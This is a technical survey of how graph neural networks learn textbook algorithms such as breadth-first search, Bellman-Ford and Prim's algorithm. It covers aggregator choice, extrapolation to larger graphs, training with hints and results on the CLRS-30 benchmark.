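Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford are correct on every graph with positive weights, finish within n − 1 steps and fit the message-passing form exactly. If a network fails to learn them, the difficulty of the problem is not to blame, whereas it may be when a network fails on a hard colouring problem. Veličković and colleagues trained networks on the intermediate states of both algorithms, and of Prim's algorithm for spanning trees, using graphs of only 20 nodes. They had in mind a programmer, who can inspect only small graphs by hand but has to write a procedure that works on graphs of any size.

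### The network and its targets

For an algorithm A, each step of the network's computation has four parts:

$$z_i^{(t)}=f_A\big(x_i^{(t)},h_i^{(t-1)}\big),\quad h^{(t)}=P\big(z^{(t)},e\big),\quad y_i^{(t)}=g_A\big(z_i^{(t)},h_i^{(t)}\big),\quad \tau^{(t)}=\sigma\big(T_A(h^{(t)},\bar h^{(t)})\big).$$

Here $f_A$ is the encoder, P the processor and $g_A$ the decoder. Node i's current values, such as its distance so far, are $x_i$, and the edge weights are e. Some of the decoded values $y_i$ become inputs to the next step. The termination network $T_A$ takes the hidden states and their average $\bar h$, and the function σ converts its output into a probability that the algorithm has finished. Every run ends after at most n steps.

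Each algorithm has its own encoder, decoder and termination network, but these only compute weighted sums of their inputs. So most of the computation has to happen in the processor, which all the algorithms share. The processor's hidden state has 32 numbers per node.

At every step, the training targets include the reached bits of breadth-first search, the distances of Bellman-Ford, and each node's predecessor, which is the neighbour just before it on its best route. In the four-node example, the final predecessor of c is b, b's is a, and a's is s, so following them back from c recovers the shortest path. Since a network can't take infinity as an input, the researchers replaced it with the longest shortest-path distance in the graph plus 1, which would be 5 in the example.

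The training set had 100 graphs from each of seven families: ladders, grids, random trees, Erdős–Rényi graphs, Barabási–Albert graphs, and two kinds of graph with four communities. Edge weights were random numbers between 0.2 and 1, so two routes almost never had the same length. Each test size had five new graphs per family, 35 in all.

### The maximum against other aggregators

The table shows results at the last step, except for the distance errors, which are averages over all steps. In the attention network, each node adds up its neighbours' messages after weighting each by a learned score. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the graph as a list of edges.

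| Network | Reached bits, 100 nodes | Predecessors, 20 nodes | Predecessors, 50 nodes | Predecessors, 100 nodes | Squared distance error, 20 nodes | Squared distance error, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 99.8% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% | 0.005 | 0.238 |
| Mean | 21.4% | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.021 | 91.6 |
| Sum | 98.6% | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% | 0.156 | ∞ |
| Attention | 99.97% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 44.9% | 43.5 | 183.6 |
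| LSTM | 63.4% | 47.0% | 35.2% | 27.3% | 3.86 | 74.4 |

The mean and the maximum perform similarly on 20-node graphs, the size used in training, where the mean gets 93% of predecessors right. Testing only at that size would not show most of the difference between them.

Accuracy at the last step can also hide a shortcut. If a network marks every node of a connected graph as reached straight away, its final answer is still correct. Veličković and colleagues call this "cheating". Averaging accuracy over all steps helps to expose it. On 100-node graphs, the attention network averaged 92.3% accuracy on reached bits, while the maximum network averaged 99.9%.

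The maximum network predicts 89% of predecessors correctly, but if errors were independent, it would get a whole ten-edge path right only about 30% of the time ($0.888^{10}$). Its distances are also inaccurate. Their squared error of 0.238 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.49, not far below the average edge weight of 0.6.

On graphs of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 nodes, predecessor accuracy fell to 76%, 73% and 68%. Training on 100-node graphs instead raised accuracy at 1,000 nodes to 96%. The network trained on small graphs still predicted most predecessors correctly on graphs far larger than 20 nodes, but it hadn't learned Bellman-Ford exactly.

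### What a second algorithm added

The same study varied the training targets for the maximum network. The table gives predecessor accuracy at the last step.

| Training targets | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of both algorithms together | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Breadth-first search first, then Bellman-Ford | 95.5% | 88.7% | 83.2% |
| Steps of Bellman-Ford only | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
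| Predecessors only, no intermediate steps | 95.6% | 85.9% | 78.8% |

Joint training clearly helped. The researchers also conclude that supervising the distances has a clear benefit, but the table supports this only in combination with breadth-first search. Training on Bellman-Ford's steps alone gave worse results than training on no steps for graphs of 20 and 50 nodes, and slightly better results for graphs of 100. Saldyt and Kambhampati's later comparison, in which networks without hints did at least as well as those with them, is consistent with these results. The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

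Veličković and colleagues explain the benefit of joint training with information theory. Let X be the input, and $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the outputs of the two algorithms. If the algorithms share subroutines, they argue, then knowing one output reduces the uncertainty H about the other:

$$H(Y_A\mid X) > H(Y_A\mid Y_B, X).$$

Taken literally, this can't be right, because both algorithms are deterministic. The input fixes both outputs, so both sides are zero. The argument might still hold loosely for a network that can't extract everything from its input.

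The value used in place of infinity may be a more concrete reason. In the four-node example it is 5, which is also c's distance after step 2. The distance alone therefore does not show whether the algorithm has reached c, but the bit from breadth-first search does.

### Prim's algorithm

A minimum spanning tree connects all the nodes of a graph using edges with the smallest possible total weight. Prim's algorithm grows one from a starting node by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that leads to a new node. In the example, it starts at s and adds a, then b through a, then c.

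Teaching the steps made a much larger difference here. On 100-node graphs, the network with maximum aggregation attached 90% of nodes to the right predecessor, compared with 24% for the same network trained without the sequence of steps. But its accuracy in choosing which node to add next fell from 88% on 20-node graphs to 41% on 100-node graphs. Maximum aggregation suits finding a node's lightest edge into the tree, because that only requires comparing the node's neighbours. Choosing the next node requires comparing candidates across the whole graph, and larger graphs have more candidates with nearly equal weights.

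### Learning a loop or only its body

 Good algorithmic alignment, as *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) summarises it, means that each part of the algorithm is easy for the matching part of the network to learn. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, gave the formal definition. Bellman-Ford consists of two loops around a single line:

```
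repeat n − 1 times:
    for every node v:
        x_v ← min(x_v, smallest x_u + w_uv over neighbours u)
```

A plain feedforward network, which receives the whole graph as one long list of numbers, has to learn all of this, including the loops. A message-passing network's architecture already repeats the step and applies it at every node, so the network only has to learn the last line.

To make this precise, let C(f) be the number of training examples a module (a small network such as M or U) needs to learn the function f. Learning f means coming within an error ε of it on all but a fraction δ of inputs from the training distribution. Suppose a network has k modules, and replacing them with the functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$ would make the whole network compute the right answer. The network then aligns with the algorithm at level m if

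$$k\cdot\max_i C(f_i)\le m.$$

A small m means good alignment. Under simplifying assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that about m examples are enough to learn the whole task. One application is summing $(X_i-X_j)^2$ over all pairs of ℓ objects. A message-passing network learns one function and reuses it for every pair, while a plain network has to learn a term for each pair, so the bound on the number of examples is larger for the plain network by a factor of order ℓ².

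The theorem assumes that each module trains in turn on correct intermediate labels, which is close to training with hints. It gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, so it does not prove that a badly aligned network must fail. It also covers only new inputs from the training distribution, not larger graphs.

Xu and colleagues' 2019 experiments support the idea on such inputs. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, so differences in test accuracy came from generalisation. In a shortest-path game with unknown costs, only message-passing networks with at least four iterations generalised well. Four iterations gave 94% accuracy and seven gave 95%. Textbook Bellman-Ford needs seven iterations on this task, so the four-iteration network can't be following it step by step. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to an optimised version of the algorithm.

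In another task, networks had to output the difference between the largest and smallest of a set of values. A plain network scored 9%, but it scored 100% when the researchers sorted the objects by value first, because it then only had to subtract one value from another.

### Straight lines outside the training range

The theory of alignment needed an extension to cover larger graphs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied feedforward networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far from the training data, such a network becomes linear along any direction from the origin. For a direction v and a point $x_0=tv$,

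$$f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)\to\beta_v h \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope. The difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network trained in infinitely small steps, but in experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines also fitted the predictions almost perfectly just outside the training range.

Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −1 and 1, and beyond 1 it continues in a straight line with the slope it reached there. At x = 3 it outputs 5 instead of 9, and more training examples between −1 and 1 wouldn't change that.

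Linear functions are the exception, because continuing in a straight line is correct for them. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that a network can extrapolate if the architecture or the input already contains the nonlinear parts of the task, so that the modules only have to learn linear functions. In Bellman-Ford, the message $x_u+w_{uv}$ is linear but the minimum is not, so with a minimum aggregator M only has to learn an addition. A maximum aggregator also works if M flips the sign, because $\min(a,b)=-\max(-a,-b)$.

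A sum aggregator leaves the minimum to M and U. They can approximate it, for example with

$$\min_u a_u\approx-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_u e^{-\beta a_u}$$

for a large β. But the exponential and the logarithm are curved, so a ReLU network that has learned both inside the training range will get them wrong outside it.

### A node that gains neighbours

A network can fail in this way even when every number it receives is familiar. Suppose that one neighbour of a node offers a route of length d and every other neighbour offers one of length d + 2. The right distance is d, however many neighbours there are. If every training node has three neighbours, the offers sum to 3d + 4, so U can recover d by subtracting 4 and dividing by 3. With a mean aggregator, U can subtract 4/3. Both rules are exact on all the training data. With d = 2, they give the following results:

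| Neighbours | Right distance | Rule learned with sum | Rule learned with mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.67 | 2.27 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 22 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 132.67 | 2.65 | 2 |

The jump from 3 to 18 neighbours is realistic, because in one of the families with four communities, each node has about 3 neighbours in a 20-node graph and about 18 in a 100-node graph. If every node has 18 neighbours, the rule learned with a sum multiplies distances by about 6 at each step, or by about 60 million over ten steps. This growth probably explains the infinite error in the first table, which Veličković and colleagues also attribute to exploding messages.

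The mean's error is smaller but still matters, because choosing a predecessor depends on small differences. Averaging also weakens the signal in breadth-first search. One reached neighbour out of three gives a mean of 0.33, but one out of 18 gives 0.06, which may fall below the threshold the network learned. This could be why the mean network got only 21% of reached bits right on 100-node graphs. The researchers attribute the result to the network devoting most of its capacity to shortest paths.

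The maximum did best in 2019, even though researchers generally favoured the sum because it is better at telling graphs apart, according to the essay in The Gradient. The extrapolation theory came a year later, so it explains the result only in hindsight.

### The training graphs still matter

The 2020 hypothesis is only that, for a suitably aligned network, some training set exists from which gradient descent learns the right function. The proof covers just one simple task, finding the largest degree in a graph, with a one-layer network that takes a maximum over all nodes.

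Even there, the training graphs have to vary in the right way. If $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are a graph's largest and smallest degrees, and $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\min}$ are the numbers of nodes that have them, the vectors

$$\big(d_{\max},\ d_{\min},\ d_{\max}N_{\max},\ d_{\min}N_{\min}\big)$$

from the training graphs must span all four dimensions. Rings fail this test, because a ring of n nodes always gives (2, 2, 2n, 2n). In the experiments, networks trained on rings or ladders did extrapolate worse than those trained on trees or general graphs.

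The 2020 paper has no such theorem for shortest paths. Its general result for linear functions requires training inputs in every direction, including negative ones, but distances and positive weights cover only part of the space. Later papers, including *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025), prove results about trained shortest-path networks.

For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues found that networks with a minimum aggregator extrapolated worst when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. They suspect that such graphs lead to degenerate solutions. That seems plausible, because in a very sparse graph such as a tree, there is only one route between any two nodes, so the network never has to compare routes. In a dense graph, almost every shortest path has few edges, so the network rarely has to pass distances along many edges.

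Veličković and colleagues obtained a similar result by training the maximum network on a single family of 20-node graphs. The table shows predecessor accuracy on 100-node graphs.

| Training graphs | Trees | Ladders | Erdős–Rényi | Four communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees only | 97.3% | 92.6% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Erdős–Rényi only | 63.3% | 65.9% | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| All seven families | 97.8% | 91.5% | 89.7% | 79.7% |

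All three networks have the same architecture and are equally aligned with Bellman-Ford, but training evidently found different functions. The network trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs also got only 82% of reached bits right on trees, where searches run much deeper. Alignment describes which functions are easy to learn, but several functions may fit the training graphs about equally well, and alignment alone doesn't ensure that training finds the algorithm among them.

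### Message passing as dynamic programming

The 2019 paper claimed more broadly that message-passing networks align with dynamic programming in general, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, pointed out that the evidence for this was little more than the single example of Bellman-Ford, and asked whether anyone had "truly" demonstrated the alignment.

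A dynamic program can be described as three operations. Expanding a problem lists the smaller problems it depends on, scoring rates each of their answers, and recombining merges the scores. In Bellman-Ford, expanding a node lists its neighbours, scoring adds an edge weight to a neighbour's distance, and recombining takes the minimum. Treating every subproblem as a node turns the computation into message passing on a graph.

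The difficulty is that neural networks mostly multiply and add, while path algorithms add and take minimums. When Bellman-Ford updates b at step 2 of the example, it takes the smaller of the distances through s and a, which is min(0 + 4, 1 + 2) = 3. Multiplying and adding the same numbers gives 0 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 2. Dudzik and Veličković therefore define a common template that leaves the two operations unspecified. It copies node values onto edges, combines the values on each edge into a message, and merges the messages arriving at each node. This shows that data flows the same way in both, but the network still has to learn the right arithmetic.

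The template does suggest better designs. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the distance between every pair of nodes i and j by checking whether a detour through a third node k is shorter:

$$d_{ij}\leftarrow\min(d_{ij},\ d_{ik}+d_{kj}).$$

Each comparison in Floyd-Warshall involves three nodes, but an ordinary message involves only two. Messages over triples, which match this structure more closely, raised average accuracy on edge-centred tasks from 35% to 39% on a benchmark of textbook algorithms. In one pair of models, accuracy on Floyd-Warshall itself was 7.5% without them and 9.0% with them.

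### Paths of a thousand nodes

The tests on 1,500-node graphs are weaker evidence about long computations than the graphs' size suggests, because two nodes in this study's Erdős–Rényi graphs of that size are typically three or four edges apart. By comparison, crossing a ladder graph with 1,500 nodes takes about 750 edges.

Long paths magnify errors too small to notice in training. Suppose every edge has weight 1 and the learned message is $1.001\,x_u+w_{uv}$, so each step inflates the distance so far by 0.1%. The computed distance is then 19.17 instead of 19 at the end of a 20-node path, and about 1,714 instead of 999 at the end of a 1,000-node path.

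Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, wrote that, as far as they knew, no neural network had yet solved shortest paths on graphs more than 100 edges across. Their recurrent network has a layer that can reproduce a Bellman-Ford step exactly, and it learns when to stop without any supervision of its steps. After step k it computes a confidence $c_k$ that it has finished, and its output is an average of all its hidden states, in which state k has weight

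$$p_k=c_k\prod_{i<k}(1-c_i).$$

On long runs, even low confidence at each step can give unfinished states almost all the weight in the output. If $c_k$ is 0.01 at every step, the first 1,000 states get 99.996% of the weight. To allow longer runs, the researchers made the confidence decay over time.

Tang and colleagues also removed all constant terms from the network's modules, so that multiplying every edge weight by λ multiplies the output by λ, as it does for shortest distances. A network that is accurate for weights between 0 and 1 is then just as accurate, in relative terms, for weights between 0 and 100. They call this a partial solution, and long paths remain difficult. Near the end of a 1,000-node path, the network has to add a weight of 1 to a distance of about 1,000, and rescaling a 20-node graph with similar weights cannot produce that ratio.

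Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer took up the same problem in *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2022), training recurrent networks end to end on small graphs and running them on much larger ones. They credit regularisation of the hidden state, messages that depend on both ends of an edge, and skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers. The regularisation presumably keeps hidden states from drifting outside the range that occurred in training.

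Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *Flood and Echo Net*, changed the order of the messages instead. A wave of messages starts at one node, spreads outwards layer by layer and then returns. On a 1,000-node path, ordinary message passing needs 999 rounds and about two million messages to get from one end to the other, while one wave out and back needs 1,998 messages. The researchers report better generalisation to larger graphs on several algorithmic tasks.

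The wave still passes through 999 successive learned updates as it moves outward, so small errors can build up as before. The design also uses an ordinary program to compute each node's distance from the origin, in edges, before the network runs. If the origin is the source of a breadth-first search, these distances already give the layers that the network is supposed to learn to find.

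## Thirty textbook algorithms in one benchmark

The early studies of breadth-first search and shortest paths are hard to compare because each research group chose its own graphs, training targets and scores. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common test. Its dataset is usually called CLRS-30, where CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*.

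The researchers began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept thirty. They left out NP-hard problems because they wanted reliable answers for large inputs, and tasks whose answer is a number because networks can represent numbers in different ways. They also left out algorithms that need new memory as they run, such as merge sort. Twelve of the thirty are graph algorithms. The others cover sorting, searching, dynamic programming, greedy choice, string matching, geometry and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

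The benchmark represents every task as a graph, so a single message-passing network can attempt all thirty. Each node is a list item in sorting and a character in string matching. In the original dataset, training instances have 16 nodes and test instances have 64, except in string matching, where they have 20 and 80.

### A breadth-first search as inputs, hints and outputs

For breadth-first search on the four-node graph with edges s–a, s–b, a–b and b–c, the inputs are the edges, a marker on the source s, and a position for each node. The positions of s, a, b and c are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They identify the nodes, and the reference algorithm breaks ties by choosing the node with the lower position.

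The hints are each node's reached bit and its current predecessor. A node without a predecessor points to itself.

| Step | Reached | s points to | a points to | b points to | c points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | s | a | b | c |
| 1 | s, a, b | s | s | s | c |
| 2 | s, a, b, c | s | s | s | b |

The output is the last row of pointers. To predict it, the network scores every pair of nodes, and each node points to the node with which it scores highest. The benchmark's designers tried to compress the hints so that a network can compute each hint from the previous one in a single message-passing step.

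For tasks like this, the benchmark's score is the share of correct pointers. If a network gets everything right except that c points to a, it scores 75%. Some tasks instead ask which nodes or edges have a certain property. The score is then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where TP counts correct marks, FP wrong marks and FN missed ones. A network gets no credit for the many nodes or edges that it rightly leaves unmarked.

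A predicted pointer can differ from the reference and still be correct. If the example also had an edge a–c, then a and b would be equally good predecessors of c. The reference algorithm picks a, so a network that picks b loses a point, although its path is just as short. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) therefore treats the share of graphs on which every pointer matches as only a lower bound on correctness for breadth-first and depth-first search.

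### From 52% to 97%

The first five baseline networks averaged between 38.0% and 52.3% over the thirty algorithms. Poor fit does not explain these scores, because the message-passing network with a maximum aggregator scored 96.6% on new 16-node instances but only 51.0% on the larger test instances.

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, changed both the training data and the architecture. They generated new instances throughout training, with 4 to 16 nodes and varying numbers of edges. They added messages over triples of nodes and a gate that lets a node keep its old vector, since many algorithms change only a few nodes at each step. For sorting, they used a decoder that pushes the output towards a valid ordering.

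With a separate network for each algorithm, the average rose to 74.1%, from 50.8% for the best baseline. Both figures are averages over eight categories, so the one largest-sum task counts as much as all twelve graph algorithms together. The new score is 76.0% when averaged over the thirty algorithms. Ibarz and colleagues then trained one processor on all thirty algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. This "generalist" matched the separate networks on average.

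*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the encoder its own round of message passing. During training, it also adds a decoder that has to recover the current hints from the encoder's vectors, so the encoder cannot discard them. With the processor from Ibarz and colleagues, these changes raised the average from 83.63% to 87.11%. Hiding some of the hints and training the encoder to infer them from the rest raised it to 88.41%, although that figure is the best of five masking ratios and so probably a little optimistic. With a plain linear encoder, reconstruction brought only marginal gains.

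The 83.63% baseline is for the same architecture that scored 76.0% in 2022, and another 2026 paper lists it at 80.04%. These scores vary by about twice the gain from reconstruction, so small differences between papers are weak evidence, and the comparison within Huang and colleagues' paper is more reliable.

The best current networks keep a vector for every pair of nodes. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) computes the vector for the pair (i, k) using the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) for every intermediate node j, much as the Floyd-Warshall algorithm checks whether going through j shortens the path from i to k. The network averages 96.64% on the benchmark when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh instances, and 90.13% when trained on the benchmark's fixed dataset.

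*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the highest averages, 97.04% with one network per task and 97.20% with one network for all thirty. This design also works on pairs of nodes, but half of its channels count the intermediate nodes that satisfy learned yes-or-no tests and output only comparisons of those counts. The lead is narrow, and the separate networks beat FloydNet on 10 tasks, tie on 7 and lose on 13. The shared network reaches 97.20% with extra rounds for depth-first search and a changed input scale for task scheduling. It averages 96.92% when every task is limited to eight rounds.

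| Algorithm | First message-passing network | Ibarz and colleagues | Recurrent aggregator | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 92.0% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Prim | 69.1% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 99.7% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 26.7% | 48.5% | 27.5% | 96.2% |
| Depth-first search | 6.5% | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Heapsort | 10.9% | 31.0% | 93.1% | 100% |
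| Quickselect | 1.4% | 0.5% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 2.5% | 19.5% | 4.5% | 99.4% |
| Matrix chain order | 79.8% | 91.7% | 25.1% | 91.5% |

Quickselect finds the item at a given rank in a list, such as the tenth-smallest, Knuth-Morris-Pratt finds a pattern in a text, and matrix chain order finds the order of multiplying matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. The "recurrent aggregator" column shows results for a 2024 network by Xu and Veličković that processes a node's messages one after another instead of taking their maximum. It does far better than Ibarz and colleagues' network on lists, where order matters, and far worse on matrix chain order, so the best aggregator depends on the algorithm.

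Some of the remaining errors have known causes. In a directed graph, a strong component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another. Mohsenvand found that the network usually identified the right component but chose the wrong entry point, because small training graphs rarely contain components with several entry points. Adding training graphs with many such components raised one version's score from 90.0% to 98.2%, so the architecture could learn the task when it was trained on enough of these cases.

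### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, moving each time to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest position, and turns back only when no neighbour is unvisited. On the four-node graph it goes from s to a to b to c, so node b's predecessor is a, while in breadth-first search it is s.

In breadth-first search, all nodes in a layer find their predecessors at once, using only information from their neighbours. Depth-first search has one active node at a time, and the next step depends on every node visited so far, so a single mistake can make the rest of the run wrong. On a ring with nodes numbered in order, a search from node 1 goes to 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the edge between 1 and 2 is missing, the search goes the other way round and every predecessor pointer reverses.

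The number of steps also grows differently. A depth-first search of a connected 64-node graph has to enter 63 new nodes one after another, compared with 15 in a 16-node graph. Breadth-first search on the benchmark hardly gets longer at all. Its graphs include each possible edge with probability 0.5, so two nodes in a 64-node graph have neither an edge nor a common neighbour with probability

$$0.5\times 0.75^{62}\approx 10^{-8}.$$

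Nearly every test search therefore ends within two steps. About one in ten searches on 16-node graphs of this kind needs a third step, so the test searches are slightly shallower on average than the training ones. A score of 99.9% shows that the network can handle more nodes and more neighbours, but it is almost no evidence of how the network performs on long searches.

The two algorithms also differ in theory. Finding the order in which depth-first search visits the nodes is P-complete, so if a parallel computer could always find that order in very few steps, roughly a power of log n, it could do the same for every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible. Mohsenvand concludes that, unless it is, the number of rounds a network of this design needs to be right on every graph grows faster than any power of log n.

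More rounds alone are not enough. With n rounds instead of eight, the network trained on all thirty tasks improved on depth-first search only from 73.0% to 79.6%. Another version rebuilds its state each round from the input and stored yes-or-no comparisons, so small numerical errors cannot build up. After n rounds, it was right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

### Whether hints help

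Veličković and colleagues call hints "fundamental" to progress, because a small set of inputs and outputs may not determine which algorithm produced them. On trees, for example, breadth-first and depth-first search give the same pointers. The benchmark's four sorting algorithms give the same output as one another on any list and differ only in their hints.

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with and without hints and found no gain from hints on most algorithms.

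| Network | Average with hints | Average without hints | Tasks on which training without hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing, maximum | 51.0% | 60.0% | 22 of 30 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.3% | 57.0% | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention | 44.7% | 49.5% | 16 of 30 |

The averages with hints are the same as those in the benchmark paper, whose networks received the correct hint as input half of the time during training. This practice, called teacher forcing, keeps early training stable, but correct hints are not available when the trained network is used. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it, and restoring it to their generalist network lowered performance more than undoing any other improvement. Some of the harm in the table may therefore come from teacher forcing and not from the hints themselves. The effect varies by task, however, and teacher forcing helped with simple string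 matching.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained a network on answers alone, without hints. As Mohsenvand describes it, the network instead fed back its own state for every edge. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet both with and without hints.

| Algorithm | FloydNet with hints | FloydNet without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
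| Bellman-Ford | 99.6% | 100% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

Predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks with hints had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of hints. FloydNet's published average uses the better result for each task, and ten of the thirty scores come from runs with hints. Without hints, it averages 94.81%. Mohsenvand's 97.04% also comes from training on answers alone, so a high average no longer requires hints.

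Hints seem to matter most for depth-first search. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes that an earlier network, Hint-ReLIC, reached 100% on this algorithm only with extra hints that reverse the pointers.

A high score without hints is also weaker evidence that a network has learned the named algorithm. Mahdavi and colleagues count only 24 distinct tasks when hints are removed. A network that scores 100% on "heapsort" after being trained only to output sorted lists has learned to sort, but nothing in its training favoured heapsort over quicksort. Hints do not guarantee that a network follows the named algorithm either, as shown by the network that sorted lists without running insertion sort.

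### Numbers closer together than in training

Several failures on larger instances come from the numbers the network has to compare. Node positions are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so neighbours are 1/16 apart in the 16-node training graphs and 1/64 apart in the 64-node test graphs. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a network that was perfect at depth-first search on 16-node graphs on graphs made from the first 16 nodes of 64-node graphs. The network failed, although the graphs were of a familiar kind and size, because their positions ran only from 0 to 0.25.

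To fix this, they used random positions in increasing order for half of the training graphs, so that the network could not rely on a fixed spacing. This raised accuracy from 80.7% to 92.1% on matrix chain order, but only from 25.4% to 31.7% on depth-first search.

Aggregation can also fail as the number of candidates grows. An attention network gives each candidate a weight proportional to $e^s$, where s is its score. If the right candidate scores 4 and all others score 0, it gets 78% of the weight among 16 candidates, 46% among 64 and 5% among 1,000. Taking the maximum score instead avoids this dilution, but it still depends on accurate scores.

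Mohsenvand tested both problems on a simpler task, picking the item with the highest priority from a set. Attention networks trained on at most 16 items had learned small, fixed offsets for different classes of item, between 0.002 and 0.006 of the priority range. These rarely matter with 16 random priorities, where the top two typically differ by about 0.06, but they often decide the outcome with 4,096, where the gap is about 0.0002. The networks picked the right item in 17.6% of sets of 4,096, and taking the maximum instead of a weighted average raised this only to 36.3%.

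### Larger graphs with more neighbours

The benchmark's larger test graphs also have a higher average degree than the training graphs. With an edge probability of 0.5, the average degree is 7.5 in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. To separate the effects of size and degree, Mahdavi and colleagues used graphs in which every node has the same degree. One test increased the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept the degree at 4. The other kept 32 nodes and raised the degree from 4 to 8. They trained a message-passing network without hints on 100,000 graphs and scored both single nodes and whole graphs, counting a graph as correct only if every pointer was right.

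| Algorithm | Nodes right, size changed | Graphs right, size changed | Nodes right, degree changed | Graphs right, degree changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 83.0% |
| Depth-first search | 81.8% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
| Prim | 95.3% | 53.2% | 85.7% | 4.5% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.5% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% |

The networks' performance drops mainly with graph size on depth-first search and mainly with degree on Prim's algorithm. This fits how the algorithms work, since a larger graph makes a depth-first search longer, while a higher degree gives Prim's algorithm more edges to compare at each step. The standard benchmark would not distinguish the two effects, because size and degree rise together in it.

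### What the average leaves out

A model can score well per node and still get few whole graphs right. In depth-first search, 82% of the pointers were correct, but fewer than 4% of the graphs were fully correct. The whole-graph figure matters more to someone who needs a usable route or spanning tree.

Averages also hide the variation between training runs. Mohsenvand's shared network scored 76%, 91% and 71% on depth-first search with three different seeds. Huang and colleagues' best average for the two string algorithms is 74.7%, with a spread of 18.7 points over four runs. Researchers can't pick out the good runs by testing on small instances, either. Mahdavi and colleagues trained several networks on matrix chain order. All of them scored 99.5% on 16-node instances, but on the larger ones some scored about 60% and others about 80%.

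A more serious problem is that the test graphs may contain only easy cases. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored 98.7% at finding bridges, which are edges whose removal splits a connected part of a graph in two. But nearly all bridges in the test graphs lay on chains dangling from the main part of the graph. The researchers therefore built pairs of graphs in which each graph had two dense communities. One graph had a single edge joining the communities, which was a bridge, while the other had a second joining edge, so the first was no longer a bridge.

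The network classified that edge correctly in both graphs for only 7 of 1,000 pairs. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, but giving the same answer for both graphs would succeed on none, so the network hardly responded to the second edge. It had apparently learned the shortcut of recognising dangling chains.

Testing on shallow graphs hides failures in the same way. In the official Bellman-Ford test, the longest path in each graph has only 4 to 7 edges. When Mohsenvand tested a network trained on eleven of the harder tasks, its Bellman-Ford score fell to 77.3% on deeper graphs with 256 nodes, and it scored 50.9% on chain-shaped graphs with just 64 nodes. Even the 50.9% is inflated, because about 49% of the nodes in the chain-shaped graphs are unreachable from the source and only have to point to themselves.

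Testing these designs on much larger graphs takes a lot of computation. Many CLRS networks pass messages between all pairs of nodes, whatever the edges of the input graph, so a 1,000-node graph needs a million messages per round. A network that updates every pair through every intermediate node must process a billion combinations. For this reason, *SALSA-CLRS*, which Minder, Grötschla and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses sparse and larger graphs. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on 16-node graphs and tested it on graphs of 160 nodes, one of the sizes in SALSA-CLRS. Without hints, the network kept high accuracy on breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and minimum spanning trees, while the version with hints did less well.

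## When a network provably learns an algorithm

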